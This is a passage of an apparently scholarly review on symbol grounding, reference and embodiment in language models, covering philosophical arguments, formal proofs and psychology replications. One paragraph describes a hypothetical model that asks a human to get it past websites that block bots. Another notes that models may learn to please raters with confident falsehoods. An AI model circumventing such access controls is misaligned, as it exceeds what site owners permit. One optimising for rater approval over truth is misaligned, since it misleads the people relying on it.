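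Chalmers considers five theories that might supply such a hidden nature. Strong concept empiricism holds that every concept consists partly of sensory experience or representation. This is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and Chalmers reads the current evidence as favouring amodal representation in mathematics. Strong externalism holds that all thought consists partly of relations to the environment. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a good case that this is true of thoughts about water, but his case gives no reason to think that a solitary being couldn't judge that two plus two is four. The strong extended mind thesis holds that all thinking involves active connections to tools in the environment, such as notebooks. Chalmers points out that the standard argument for the extended mind, which he and Andy Clark gave, assumes that some thinking happens without tools. Strong embodiment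 holds that all thinking consists partly of bodily processes, and strong enactivism holds that it consists partly of motor action. Chalmers cites recent reviews that favour the weaker claim that some thinking does.

Chalmers considers whether thought depends on the senses, the body or the environment. In each case, he finds a reasonable argument that some thought does, but a poor argument that all thought does. Even if strong concept empiricism were true of every human concept, it would do little to rule out machines with concepts of another kind.

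The argument's first premise is its weakest part. Someone persuaded by Searle could say that they are only imagining an elaborate calculator, and that calling its outputs judgements assumes what Chalmers needs to prove. Enactivists could say much the same about a being to which nothing matters. Chalmers himself describes his case as "more of a brisk overview than a decisive argument". Still, it shifts the burden of proof to anyone who wants to use the universal reading against AI, who has to explain why thinking as such, including arithmetic, requires senses.

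### Mary's room and the limits of pure thought

A pure thinker could think about more than numbers. Chalmers sees no obstacle to its thinking "I think, therefore I am", and it could use concepts such as cause, object and truth to speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. But he concedes that some concepts would be partly or wholly out of reach, and he explains the limits using the philosopher Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white screen, she has learned every physical fact about colour, including what happens in people's eyes and brains when they see a tomato. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. She could already use the word "red" correctly, but Chalmers thinks she had an incomplete grasp of the concept.

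At best, a pure thinker would understand "red", "loud" and "painful" only as Mary understands "red" before she sees colour. Arguably, it also couldn't fully grasp walking or dancing, and it wouldn't know how to ride a bicycle. Chalmers is less sure about space, but he is inclined to think that part of the human concept comes from perceiving space, which would leave a pure thinker with only a mathematical conception like the one in physics. It might get a concept of time by noticing that its thoughts follow one another.

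The concession about space matters more on Lakoff and Johnson's theory than Chalmers's discussion suggests. If people build most of their abstract concepts out of "up", "path" and the like, a being with a defective concept of space would have defective concepts of elections and arguments too. Chalmers could reply that the mathematical part of the concept of space is enough for reasoning about such things. To reason about an election as a race, one needs a start, a finish and an order among the runners, and none of these requires knowing what running feels like. It is an open question whether this reply works for most metaphors, but it gives a reason not to assume that the abstract concepts would be defective.

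A language model isn't a pure thinker as Chalmers defines one, because it receives and produces text. He therefore adds the ability to use language and calls the result a pure thinker/talker. It could read that Obama comes from Hawaii and was president from 2009 to 2017, and begin to think about him, much as people do with someone they know only from newspapers. A pure thinker with no link to Obama arguably couldn't think about him. The thinker/talker could also use "red" to mean whatever sighted people mean by it, though it would still lack the part of the concept that Mary gains when she leaves the room and sees the color.

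That missing part might be impossible to detect from the outside. Chalmers suggests that an ideal reasoner in Mary's place might not be able to answer any new questions after leaving, because she could already have worked out the answers from what she knew. She would then gain a felt experience without becoming more competent at using "red". A real person might improve a little, since nobody works out everything that follows from what they know.

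Chalmers applies this to language models as a dilemma. If text input counts as a sense, the models have a sense, and the argument that they can't think because they lack senses has a false premise. If it doesn't count, the possibility of thinker/talkers shows that thought and understanding don't require senses. Chalmers doesn't claim that any actual model thinks. He sets aside objections based on consciousness, biology and communicative intent, any of which might still rule out thought in these models.

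### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan defend the intermediate position that intelligence requires grounding, meaning contact with something outside a system's symbols, but not a body. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They think language models have shown that prediction is possible without grounding, but that the other three properties need it, because a system can't rank outcomes or discover what its actions cause unless something outside its symbols responds. They argue that the source of this response could be digital. They imagine a language model on a server that has to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It writes its own tools, sells code fixes online, compares what different jobs pay, and asks a cooperative human to get it past websites that block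 bots.

Ma and Narayanan answer the enactivists by treating staying alive as a difficult, long-term goal in a changing environment. They see no reason why a sufficiently difficult digital goal couldn't serve the same purpose. Enactivists would object that the goal matters to the person who set it and not to the program. This objection doesn't affect Ma and Narayanan's argument, because their definition allows an uncaring algorithm that only follows instructions to be intelligent. Their argument is therefore about competence, and an enactivist could accept it without agreeing that words mean anything to the program. Ma and Narayanan also think AI will probably become intelligent through embodiment first, because a rich enough simulated world is hard to build.

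"Grounding" covers a good deal in their argument, from rewards to the meanings of words. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that researchers call by that name, and illustrate them with the word "dog":

- Referential grounding connects a representation of "dog" to actual dogs.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory and motor representations in the same system, such as an image of a dog.
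- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "pet" and "furry".
- Communicative grounding is the process by which two speakers make sure that they mean the same thing by "dog".
- Epistemic grounding connects the word to a store of information, such as a database of facts about dogs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's dictionary problem. Connecting the word "dog" to a stored image of a dog doesn't explain reference, because the image is also a representation, and we would still need to explain what makes it an image of a dog. If it is an image of a dog because it resembles dogs or because dogs caused it, then the resemblance or causation explains the connection to dogs, and the link between word and image contributes nothing. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (2026) denies that Coelho Mollo and Millière have solved the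 problem of how vectors refer, but agrees that referential grounding is the only relevant kind.

This is a good objection to relying on links inside a system, but Harnad also wants a robot that can pick out real dogs and interact with them. Rhee reports in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) that Coelho Mollo and Millière also use "sensorimotor grounding" to mean direct contact between sensors and the world, and deny that reference requires this either. One of their examples is enriched uranium. Like quarks, it is something most people can talk about only because others have told them about it.

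### Training as a link to the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière base their account of reference on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a representation is about partly by its function. In the version of their paper published in February 2026, they set two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Tree rings meet only the first condition. They indicate a tree's age, but nothing selected them for that purpose, so a tree with a missing ring hasn't made a mistake. Some neurons in the visual cortex meet both. They respond to edges, and evolution preserved them because they do, so a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene.

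A text-trained model can carry information about uranium because people who dealt with uranium wrote about it, and other people wrote about what they had read. The model is one more link in this chain, though Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that, unlike human readers, it depends completely on other people's contact with the world.

It is harder to show that the model has the right history of selection. When a model learns to predict text, its predictions are correct if they match the text, whatever the facts are. If a document gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the correct prediction. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that feedback training changes the standard. In the best-known form of this training, the model generates several answers to a question, and people rank them by criteria that usually include truthfulness. Developers train another program to predict the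 rankings, then adjust the model so that its answers score highly. Since the truth of an answer depends on the world, this training preserves internal states because they carry information that helps the model get facts right. If its answer is still Sydney, the model has failed at one of its functions. But it doesn't have to be reliable to refer to things, because a false statement about Canberra is still about Canberra.

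One problem is that raters reward what they believe, and may prefer a confident falsehood to an awkwardly worded truth. Perhaps the model's states acquire the function of tracking what raters think about Canberra, or just what pleases them. Frogs raise a similar puzzle, because they snap at any small dark thing that moves. The habit survived because enough of those things were flies, and philosophers have long argued about whether the frog's brain represents flies or small dark things. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such worries are misguided if theories of representation are treated as scientific explanations. That may be fair for frogs, but for a model, one of the two answers is that its states represent people's opinions of Canberra instead of Canberra, and the argument was meant to get beyond what people say. The worry is weaker where raters look up the facts, or where a computer checks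 the result by running the model's code.

Another problem is that raters can assess answers on only a small share of topics. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their claim to areas where the training emphasised accuracy. This suggests that a model's word "uranium" could refer to uranium while its word for an obscure beetle refers to nothing, even though the model learned both words from text and uses them equally well. They could reply that feedback selects mechanisms for recalling facts on any topic, but they would need evidence about what feedback training changes inside a model.

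Other objections are that the account makes reference too easy or too dependent on the past. Wojciech Kryszak raises the first in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post on the Brains Blog, a philosophy of mind blog. He asks how a model differs from a PID controller, a simple device that can keep an oven at a set temperature, since people also choose the controller's settings because they guide successful behaviour. Perhaps it doesn't differ in this respect, but Coelho Mollo and Millière say in the post that a system can have states with content without understanding language or having a mind. The second objection concerns a case in which lightning strikes a blank computer and happens to produce an exact copy of a trained model. The copy would give the same answers as the original, but by their conditions it would refer to nothing because nothing had selected its states, which many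 people will find hard to accept.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text could sometimes be enough without feedback. Suppose there are 10,000 ways to describe each of 1,000 situations. A network could memorise all 10 million descriptions, but it would have much less to store if it kept track of the 1,000 situations and used some rules to put them into words, so training favours tracking the situation. Their main example is a small network that was trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and developed an internal record of the board. They expect this to happen only in limited areas, and a game with fixed rules is an especially favourable one.

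If this account is correct, a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. In a 2022 system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot to carry out, but the developers don't train the model on whether the robot succeeds. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that connecting the model to the robot doesn't help the model's words refer to anything. Training a model on the results of its own physical actions could help, because it would give the model's states a new history of selection.

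### Words with histories

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, argue that a language model's words can refer, and they don't rely on feedback training to show it. They are answering the octopus argument that a system which receives only strings of symbols can't produce words that refer. They reply that the strings in a model's training data are more than bare symbols because each has a history. The name "Peano", for instance, has passed from writer to writer since people first used it for the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and the model's use of the name continues that history.

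This reply draws on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends at least partly on things outside the speaker's head. In an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, all that many people believe about Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind had in fact found earlier. When these people use Peano's name, they still refer to him and not to Dedekind, so their belief is false. If people can refer to Peano without having met him or knowing anything true about him, a model's lack of experience doesn't prevent it from referring.

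Putnam makes a similar point about ordinary nouns with his Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different substance, XYZ, which looks and behaves like water. When people on Earth say "water", they mean H₂O, while their doubles mean XYZ, even if neither group knows any chemistry. Chalmers imagines two physically identical thinker/talkers, one on each planet, and concludes that their words would differ in the same way. He sees no obvious reason why the same couldn't be true of language models' words, if the models can refer at all.

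Kripke required that someone who inherits a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears about Napoleon and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that intentions are essential to meaning in general, because people can use the same expression to say different things on different occasions. On this view, a speaker's intentions and other attitudes have to determine which meaning is correct, and language models lack the necessary attitudes.

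This is persuasive for a sentence like "She's at the bank", which could be about money or a river. It is less clear that people need much of an intention to use the name "Peano", since most of them just use it as everyone else does. A model may well qualify if this requires only a settled tendency to follow others' use of the name and accept correction. If it requires a conscious purpose, then whether a model qualifies depends on whether models are conscious, which we can't learn from the history of the word.

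Mandelkern and Linzen's main claim is about words, and words can refer even when whatever produced them understands nothing. For example, a photocopy of a biography of Peano is about Peano. One could therefore accept their argument and still think that a language model understands no more than a photocopier does.

### The library objection

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which she calls cultural technologies. A library contains many meaningful sentences but doesn't mean anything by them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this view bibliotechnism. On this view, a model's sentences get their meaning from the people who wrote its training text.

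Unlike libraries, models often produce sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald argue that this isn't a serious problem for bibliotechnism. They start with n-gram models, simple programs that choose each word based on the few words before it. A program that had read "The mayor of Leeds resigned" and "The bishop of Leeds fell ill" might produce "The mayor of Leeds fell ill". The sentence is new and may be false, but "mayor", "Leeds" and "fell ill" still mean what they meant in the originals. Lederman and Mahowald extend this explanation to modern models.

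New names are a harder case. Suppose a user gives a model the measurements of forty unnamed craters and asks it to make up a name for the deepest. The model calls it Grumbold, and later says that Grumbold is twice as deep as its neighbour. The name seems to refer to the crater, but the model can't have borrowed that reference from an earlier writer, because none used "Grumbold" for that crater. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. A defender of bibliotechnism might say that "Grumbold" is short for "the deepest crater on the list", whose words are all borrowed, or that the name refers only because the user adopts it. Lederman and Mahowald argue that handling the problem makes bibliotechnism so complicated that it loses much of its appeal. They think it is simpler to suppose that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, and that this also predicts more of what models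 do.

They stop short of concluding that models have intentions. Their argument depends on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them explains its behaviour well. For people who find interpretationism at least somewhat plausible, the new names are evidence that models have intentions, and so evidence against the objection that nothing determines what a model's words mean. For people who think that beliefs require consciousness or a living body, the crater example shows only that a useful explanation can be false. But they can't easily go back to comparing models to libraries, because libraries don't create new names.

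### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In 2022 the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill questioned whether meaning has to involve reference. Chalmers describes their proposal as explaining the content of a model's states by conceptual role instead of reference and truth. The conceptual role of a word or concept is the part it plays in inference and in relation to other concepts. For example, a person who can infer "it is cold" and "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet", and can also combine the two again, fully understands what "and" means here. The theory also works well for "unicorn", which has a meaning although there are no unicorns for it to refer to.

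Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this account of "and", and allow that a model that learned the pattern from text might grasp the word's meaning as fully as possible. But they don't think the account extends to words like "dog". In the Twin Earth thought experiment, "water" has the same role in the reasoning of people on both planets, since both groups drink what they call water, wash in it and expect it to put out fires. Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, so conceptual role alone can't determine what it refers to. Piantadosi and Hill's supporters can reply that the two groups understand "water" equally well, so the difference in reference doesn't matter for understanding.

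On this approach, a text-trained model doesn't have to be connected to lemons to have a concept of them. Its concept may still differ from a person's, because people connect "lemon" with a taste and a wince as well as with "lime" and "sour". How much of the human concept a model has would depend on how much of that pattern of connections can be recovered from text.

Rhee combines conceptual roles with the histories of words. Rhee argues that a word refers through a referential profile, a pattern of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, social uses and corrections that leads people to converge on the same thing. Because nobody can inspect the link between another person's mind and Paris, people judge whether someone means Paris by whether they can distinguish it from Paris, Texas, accept corrections and continue the conversation sensibly. Humans build these profiles partly through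 perception and memory, while models have only the traces that human practice leaves in text, which training converts into numerical relations. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative kind of reference, but says this isn't human reference or understanding.

Rhee describes well how people judge what others are referring to, but it doesn't follow that reference is just a matter of passing these tests. If it were, any model that used "Paris" well enough would refer to Paris by definition, and Harnad's question about how words connect to things would be dropped without being answered. Rhee avoids this by keeping a causal chain that runs from Paris through human practice and writing to the numbers inside the model. The profile explains how the model can use the connection, but it is a connection to Paris because of the chain, as in Mandelkern and Linzen's account.

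## Mathematical results on what text can determine

Bender and Koller's octopus argument relies on the premise that expressions alone carry too little information for anyone to learn what they mean. Several researchers have tried to replace this premise with something they could prove. Some of their results concern learnability, or what a learner could find out from text, while others concern structure, or the relations among words or sentences. A proof about either may leave open whether words refer to anything.

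### Learning which expressions are equal

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues ask whether a learner could ever find out enough about what programs do from the tests in Bender and Koller's example of computer code. They model a test as an assertion, which states whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. Their imaginary learner can ask about any two expressions in any context and always gets a true answer. Real text is far less helpful, so nobody could find out anything from its assertions that this learner can't.

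Their stand-in for understanding is emulation, which takes two programs. The emulator asks as many questions as it needs and turns each expression into a representation, such as a number. The other program receives two representations and a context, and has to decide without further questions whether the expressions are equal there. Emulation succeeds if, for every context κ and all expressions e and e′ that can occur in it,

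⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ)

where ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of e in κ, μ is the emulator and δ is the program that compares. The same two programs have to work for a whole class of languages, because the learner doesn't know in advance which one it faces.

The positive theorem is about strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. In arithmetic, 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. The programming language Python isn't strongly transparent, since x may be 2 in one program and 50 in another.

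According to the theorem, a learner can emulate every strongly transparent language, and the proof gives a procedure for doing so. The emulator goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and checks whether each one equals the expression in question. It stops at the first that does and records that string's place in the order. It stops at 8 for both 2+6 and 5+3, so they get the same number, while 4+5 gets a different one. The search always ends, because at worst it reaches the expression itself.

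A learner that follows this recipe learns that 2+6 and 5+3 are equal, but learns nothing about eight apples. The theorem is therefore about whether a system can learn which expressions have the same meaning, and it doesn't address what they refer to. Merrill and colleagues accept this, writing that an ungrounded system can't understand meaning if meaning is a matter of identifying things in the real world.

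The negative theorem uses a family of small languages based on Python. Each language has a hidden number M, and its programs check whether some number n is less than M. The learner has to represent the check so that the comparing program can determine when it is true. Suppose the learner queries n = 10, n = 500 and n = 1,000,000, and the check is true each time. These answers fit an infinite M, which would make the check always true, but they also fit M = 1,000,001, which would make it false for every n above 1,000,000. However many queries the learner makes before it stops, both an infinite M and some finite M will fit the answers, so no emulator works for the whole family.

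This impossibility proof is narrow. Emulation is easy for a learner that knows M, and if n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by asking a few questions that each halve the range. A body wouldn't help, because a robot that typed in numbers and watched the programs run would get the same information that the assertions provide. After any finite number of trials, it couldn't tell a huge M from an infinite one. Every learner faces this difficulty, because finite evidence can't settle a claim about infinitely many cases.

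English breaks several of the assumptions. It isn't strongly transparent, since "she" picks out different people in different sentences, so the positive theorem doesn't cover it. In the formal languages, an expression's value depends only on the surrounding text, whereas the truth of "that dog is asleep" depends on the dog. Writers also disagree with one another. Merrill and colleagues show that if the learner hears only that at least one author would call two expressions equal, even infinitely many assertions may not settle whether they are. Emulation also allows no errors, though a person who occasionally misreads a sentence still understands English. Merrill and colleagues expect natural language to be harder to learn than their examples, but they say they haven't proved anything about it.

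Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested whether ordinary training comes close to what the positive theorem shows is possible. They trained a small GPT-2-style model on hundreds of millions of equations between logical formulas, such as "(true and false) = (false or false)" written in symbols. Then they trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity, whether two new formulas had the same value. It was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 50% for an untrained network. When they changed the rules so that a symbol's value depended on other parts of the formula, accuracy fell to about 80%, so context made meaning harder to learn but far from impossible. Leaving trivial equations of the form a = a out of the training data had an even larger effect, with accuracy staying at chance.

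Wu and colleagues also prove that reports of belief make English non-transparent. Superman is Clark Kent, but Lois Lane can believe that Superman is a hero without believing that Clark Kent is one. Their classifiers did no better than chance at detecting such differences in GPT-2 and BERT. Both models are old, so this result is weak evidence about current ones.

### Reading entailment from what people leave out

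Meaning also involves entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", so people who have just said the first seldom add the second. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves a theorem based on this observation.

The simplest version assumes speakers who choose at random among the true things they could say, with stopping as a further option. Suppose John has no cats, one cat or two, each with probability 1/3, and the speaker knows which. The speaker can say A, "John has a cat", or B, "John has two cats". If John has two cats, the speaker can say A, say B or stop, each with probability 1/3. If he has one, the speaker can say A or stop, each with probability 1/2. The probabilities that a text begins with particular pairs of sentences are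 then:

- B followed by A: 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27
- B followed by B: 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27
- A followed by B: 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27
- A followed by A: 1/3 × (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/3) = 13/108

After B, the speaker is as likely to say A as to repeat B, which for such speakers happens exactly when B entails A. After A, the speaker is much less likely to say B than to repeat A, so A doesn't entail B. Someone who knew these frequencies could work out the entailment without having heard of cats.

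Real speakers don't choose at random, so the main theorem assumes cooperative speakers, as the philosopher Paul Grice described them. They try to tell the listener something new and to be brief. The probability that a speaker with beliefs w produces a text z is proportional to exp(α·I(z; w) − c(z)), where I is the information that z gives the listener about w, c is the cost of saying z, and α is the weight the speaker gives to informing people. For such speakers, x entails y if and only if

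p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

where $ marks the end of the text. The right-hand side compares saying y twice in a row with saying it once and stopping. Since the repetition tells the listener nothing, this ratio measures how readily speakers say y when it is uninformative. The left-hand side makes the same comparison after x. If the two are equal, y is as uninformative after x as it is after itself, so x must already have implied it. In a later correction, the researchers noted that the two sides can also match when x and y nearly contradict each other.

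The theorem applies to an ideal model that assigns every text its exact probability. Estimating these probabilities by counting sentences becomes impractical as sentences get longer. Merrill and colleagues estimate that four-word sentences would require about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 had, and ten-word sentences about 10¹⁷. A neural network can estimate the probability of a sentence that was not in its training data, but the formula also needs the probability that a sentence is immediately repeated. Such repetitions are so rare that training does little to correct errors in the network's estimates of them.

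They also prove, more generally, that if every difference in meaning makes some difference to what people write, an ideal model's probabilities determine all relations of meaning between sentences. But the proof doesn't provide a method for extracting these relations, and there may be no method that a computer could carry out.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on models from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 2, using sentence pairs that people had already labelled for entailment. The models' probabilities distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance, and on the broadest sets of sentences, models that predicted text better also distinguished entailment better. But entailed sentences were more likely continuations than others, when the formula predicted they would be less likely. The predicted direction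 held only for some constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

The most likely explanation is that people repeat themselves more than Grice's principles allow. Real writers repeat a point for emphasis or spell out the conclusion of an argument. In samples of books, encyclopedia articles, news, reviews and online answers, Merrill and colleagues found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them. For their cooperative speakers, the figure should be at most about 0.005%. The researchers add that errors in the models' probabilities could also have reversed the result.

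Entailment leaves a pattern in text that models learn, but the theory predicted the wrong pattern. Finding that error required sentence pairs that people had labelled. Both papers concern structure and whether a model can learn it, not reference. Entailment connects sentences to other sentences, and a person can infer "a cat" from "two cats" without knowing what a cat is.

### How many words need grounding

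*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé, Harnad and colleagues, 2014) calculates how many words a learner with only a dictionary would already have to know to work out the rest. It treats a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word it defines.

An invented three-word dictionary illustrates the method. It defines "hot" as "not cold", "cold" as "not hot" and "warm" as "between hot and cold". "Hot" and "cold" form a loop, so nobody can learn either from the dictionary alone, but someone who knows one of them can learn the other and then "warm". Someone can learn a whole dictionary from a set of known words if the set includes at least one word from every loop. The smallest such set is called a minimal grounding set. This dictionary has two, "hot" alone and "cold" alone, and real dictionaries have a huge number.

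To find the kernel, the researchers repeatedly removed every word that defines no other word, until no such words remained. In the example, this leaves "hot" and "cold". Most of a real kernel is its core, a large group of words in which a chain of definitions leads from every word to every other, and no definition uses a word from outside the group. The core can't define everything else, because there are small loops of definitions outside it.

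| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Core | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (8.9%) | 2,009 (8.0%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (7.5%) | 1,786 (5.8%) | 452 (1.5%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12.0%) | 7,977 (8.7%) | 1,396 (1.5%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (11.5%) | 6,392 (7.5%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |

The sets for the two larger dictionaries are approximate, because finding the smallest set is so hard that several days of computing gave only nearly optimal answers. The Cambridge and Longman sets are still surprisingly small, about a fifth the size of the 2,000-word vocabulary that the dictionaries' editors aimed to use in their definitions.

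These figures rest on some generous simplifications. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech. They also ignored word order and left out words such as "if", which Harnad says have uses but no referents, so the learner must already know how to read a sentence. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, got larger kernels when they translated eight dictionaries into a notation that separates some of the senses of a word. The smallest grounding sets may therefore be larger too. Harnad also acknowledges that definitions are only approximate. For example, someone who knew "cold" only as "not hot" would call lukewarm tea cold.

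If the figures are roughly right, a person could in principle learn more than 98% of a dictionary's words from definitions. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues don't think anyone learns that way, and expect people to keep mixing experience with explanation throughout life. On Harnad's premises, a text-trained model lacks direct grounding for only a few hundred or a thousand words, but without those it has no grounding at all.

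The graph doesn't establish Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues' claim that grounding has to come before definitions, because its arrows record which words a definition uses, not the order in which anyone learned them. The result describes the structure of definitions and leaves open what reference is and how a learner achieves it. A word in a loop also doesn't necessarily name something people can see or touch. In Goulet and colleagues' graphs, the words that remained after each reduction tended to be more abstract, although people also learn them younger.

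### When a pattern of words fits the world in only one way

Relations among words can narrow down what the words might stand for, sometimes to a single possibility, although Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues assume that such relations can't connect any word to the world.

Suppose someone has learned from text how similar four colour words are to one another, but not which colours they name. The colours are red, yellow, green and blue, equally spaced in that order around a circle. There are 24 ways to pair the words with the colours, but only 8 preserve every distance. The first word can go with any of the four colours, the word opposite it must go with the opposite colour, and the remaining two words can go either way round, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 pairings. The distances don't determine which of these is correct. One of the seven wrong pairings swaps red with green and yellow with blue.

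Now suppose the gaps are uneven, with red at 0°, orange at 30°, green at 110° and blue at 210°. The six distances between these hues are 30°, 80°, 100°, 110°, 150° and 180°. The two words 30° apart must mean red and orange. Only orange and green are 80° apart, so whichever of those two words is 80° from a third word means orange, and the third word means green. The remaining word means blue, so only one of the 24 pairings preserves every distance.

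Relations among words could therefore fix their referents if the things the words name form the same pattern, the pattern has no symmetries, and the learner estimates the relations accurately. If the gaps were 88°, 89°, 91° and 92°, and the estimates were off by 5°, all eight pairings would fit about equally well. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has so many relations that the pattern as a whole is unlikely to be symmetrical, though a learner might still confuse the names of two obscure beetles.

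*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites the computer scientist Anders Søgaard as arguing that reference can probably be learned from raw text, because statistical patterns of word use are stable across languages and kinds of data. Researchers have tested whether the patterns in real text and real images are similar enough for this by trying to match the two without labels. Xie and Alanwar think that text contains the relations among words but not the content that the senses give those words.

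A critic can accept the arithmetic and still deny that a unique match between words and hues amounts to reference. Making the match requires both the pattern of the words and the pattern of the hues, and a text-trained model has only the words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a sceptical view of this kind, which holds that without grounding, a system's representations have meaning only for an outside interpreter. In the colour example, the interpreter is whoever compares the words with the hues.

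The match is also unique only if we already assume that the words name hues. Four boats moored around a circular lake at 0°, 30°, 110° and 210° would fit the words just as well. One can reply that "red" is also related to "tomato", "paint" and "sunset", and that boats on a lake would not match all of those relations. The extra relations rule out many alternatives, but the critic can always imagine another collection of things with the same overall pattern.

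If a word's history is what connects it to the world, as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest, a model's word "red" refers to red even when the hues are evenly spaced and the pattern fits in eight ways. A unique match would then be neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. It would still help an observer work out, from a model's internal activity alone, what the model's words refer to.

### Information that need not come from a body

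None of these proofs and calculations requires the learner to have a body. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues believe that people ground their first words through the senses and action, but their calculation requires only that people learn those words by some means other than definitions. A learner of the hidden-number languages needs to know M, but the proof doesn't depend on how it finds out. With the evenly spaced hues, telling the learner which word means red reduces the eight pairings to two, and also telling it which word means yellow leaves one. A stationary light sensor and a helper to name two samples would be enough.

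None of these proofs supports the universal reading of the embodiment thesis, because none shows that only a body or senses could supply what is missing from text. They don't refute it either, since its defenders can say that knowing which sentences are equivalent, or which follow from which, isn't enough to grasp their meaning. The causal and constitutive readings are about people, and testing them requires experiments, because a proof about what an ideal learner could do with unlimited text doesn't show what people do.

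## Experiments on whether people use the body to understand words

If people understand "kick" by partly re-running the brain activity involved in kicking, reading the word should activate the part of the brain that controls the legs, and damage to that part should make the word harder to understand. Reading the word should also help or hinder a movement that the reader is making at the time. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tested all three predictions since about 2000. Some of the early results were striking, but when 18 laboratories tried to replicate one of the most famous, they did not find the effect.

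### Sentences that move toward and away from the body

In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked 35 people to judge whether sentences made sense. Some sentences described a movement toward the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", and others described one away, such as "You handed Art the pen". To answer yes, people moved a hand from a central button to one nearer the body or one farther away. They were faster when the hand moved in the direction the sentence described. Glenberg and Kaschak called this the action-sentence compatibility effect and attributed it to embodied simulation. On their account, someone who understands a sentence about being handed a pen simulates a movement toward the body, which makes a real movement toward the body easier and one away from it harder.

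The effect was 155 milliseconds, about 9% of the average response time of 1,766 milliseconds. That is roughly as large as the well-established semantic priming effect, in which people recognise a word like "nurse" faster just after reading "doctor". Other researchers reported similar results, but eight of the nine experiments in a later series failed to find the effect.

*A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)* (Morey, Kaschak and colleagues, 2021) reports a later, much larger test, in which Glenberg also took part. The researchers published their methods and analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data. They used a 2006 version of the task, in which people hear the sentences through headphones. Each person heard 40 sensible sentences mixed with 40 scrambled ones, such as "Art the pen handed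 you", and a coloured square showed which way to move if the sentence made sense. The researchers mainly measured the time from the start of the sentence until the person's finger left the central button. Before collecting data, they stated that an effect below 50 ms would be too small to matter and that one above 100 ms would fit the earlier literature.

They analysed 1,278 people. In the 12 laboratories that tested native English speakers, the average times were:

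| | Hand moves toward the body | Hand moves away |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence describes movement toward the body | 1,928 ms | 1,929 ms |
| Sentence describes movement away | 1,941 ms | 1,942 ms |

Response times averaged 1,935 ms both when the directions matched ((1,928 + 1,942) / 2) and when they did not ((1,929 + 1,941) / 2). The margin of error was about half a percent, or 10 ms, either way. In the six laboratories that tested fluent non-native speakers, people were about 4 ms slower when the directions matched, which is also indistinguishable from zero. No single laboratory found a significant effect.

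Some embodiment researchers think the effect was there but cancelled out across participants. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels*, a 2023 consensus paper, points out that in almost every laboratory participants formed two clusters, one faster when the directions matched and the other slower. It also argues that the procedure was complicated, since participants had to decide on every trial both whether to respond and which way to move.

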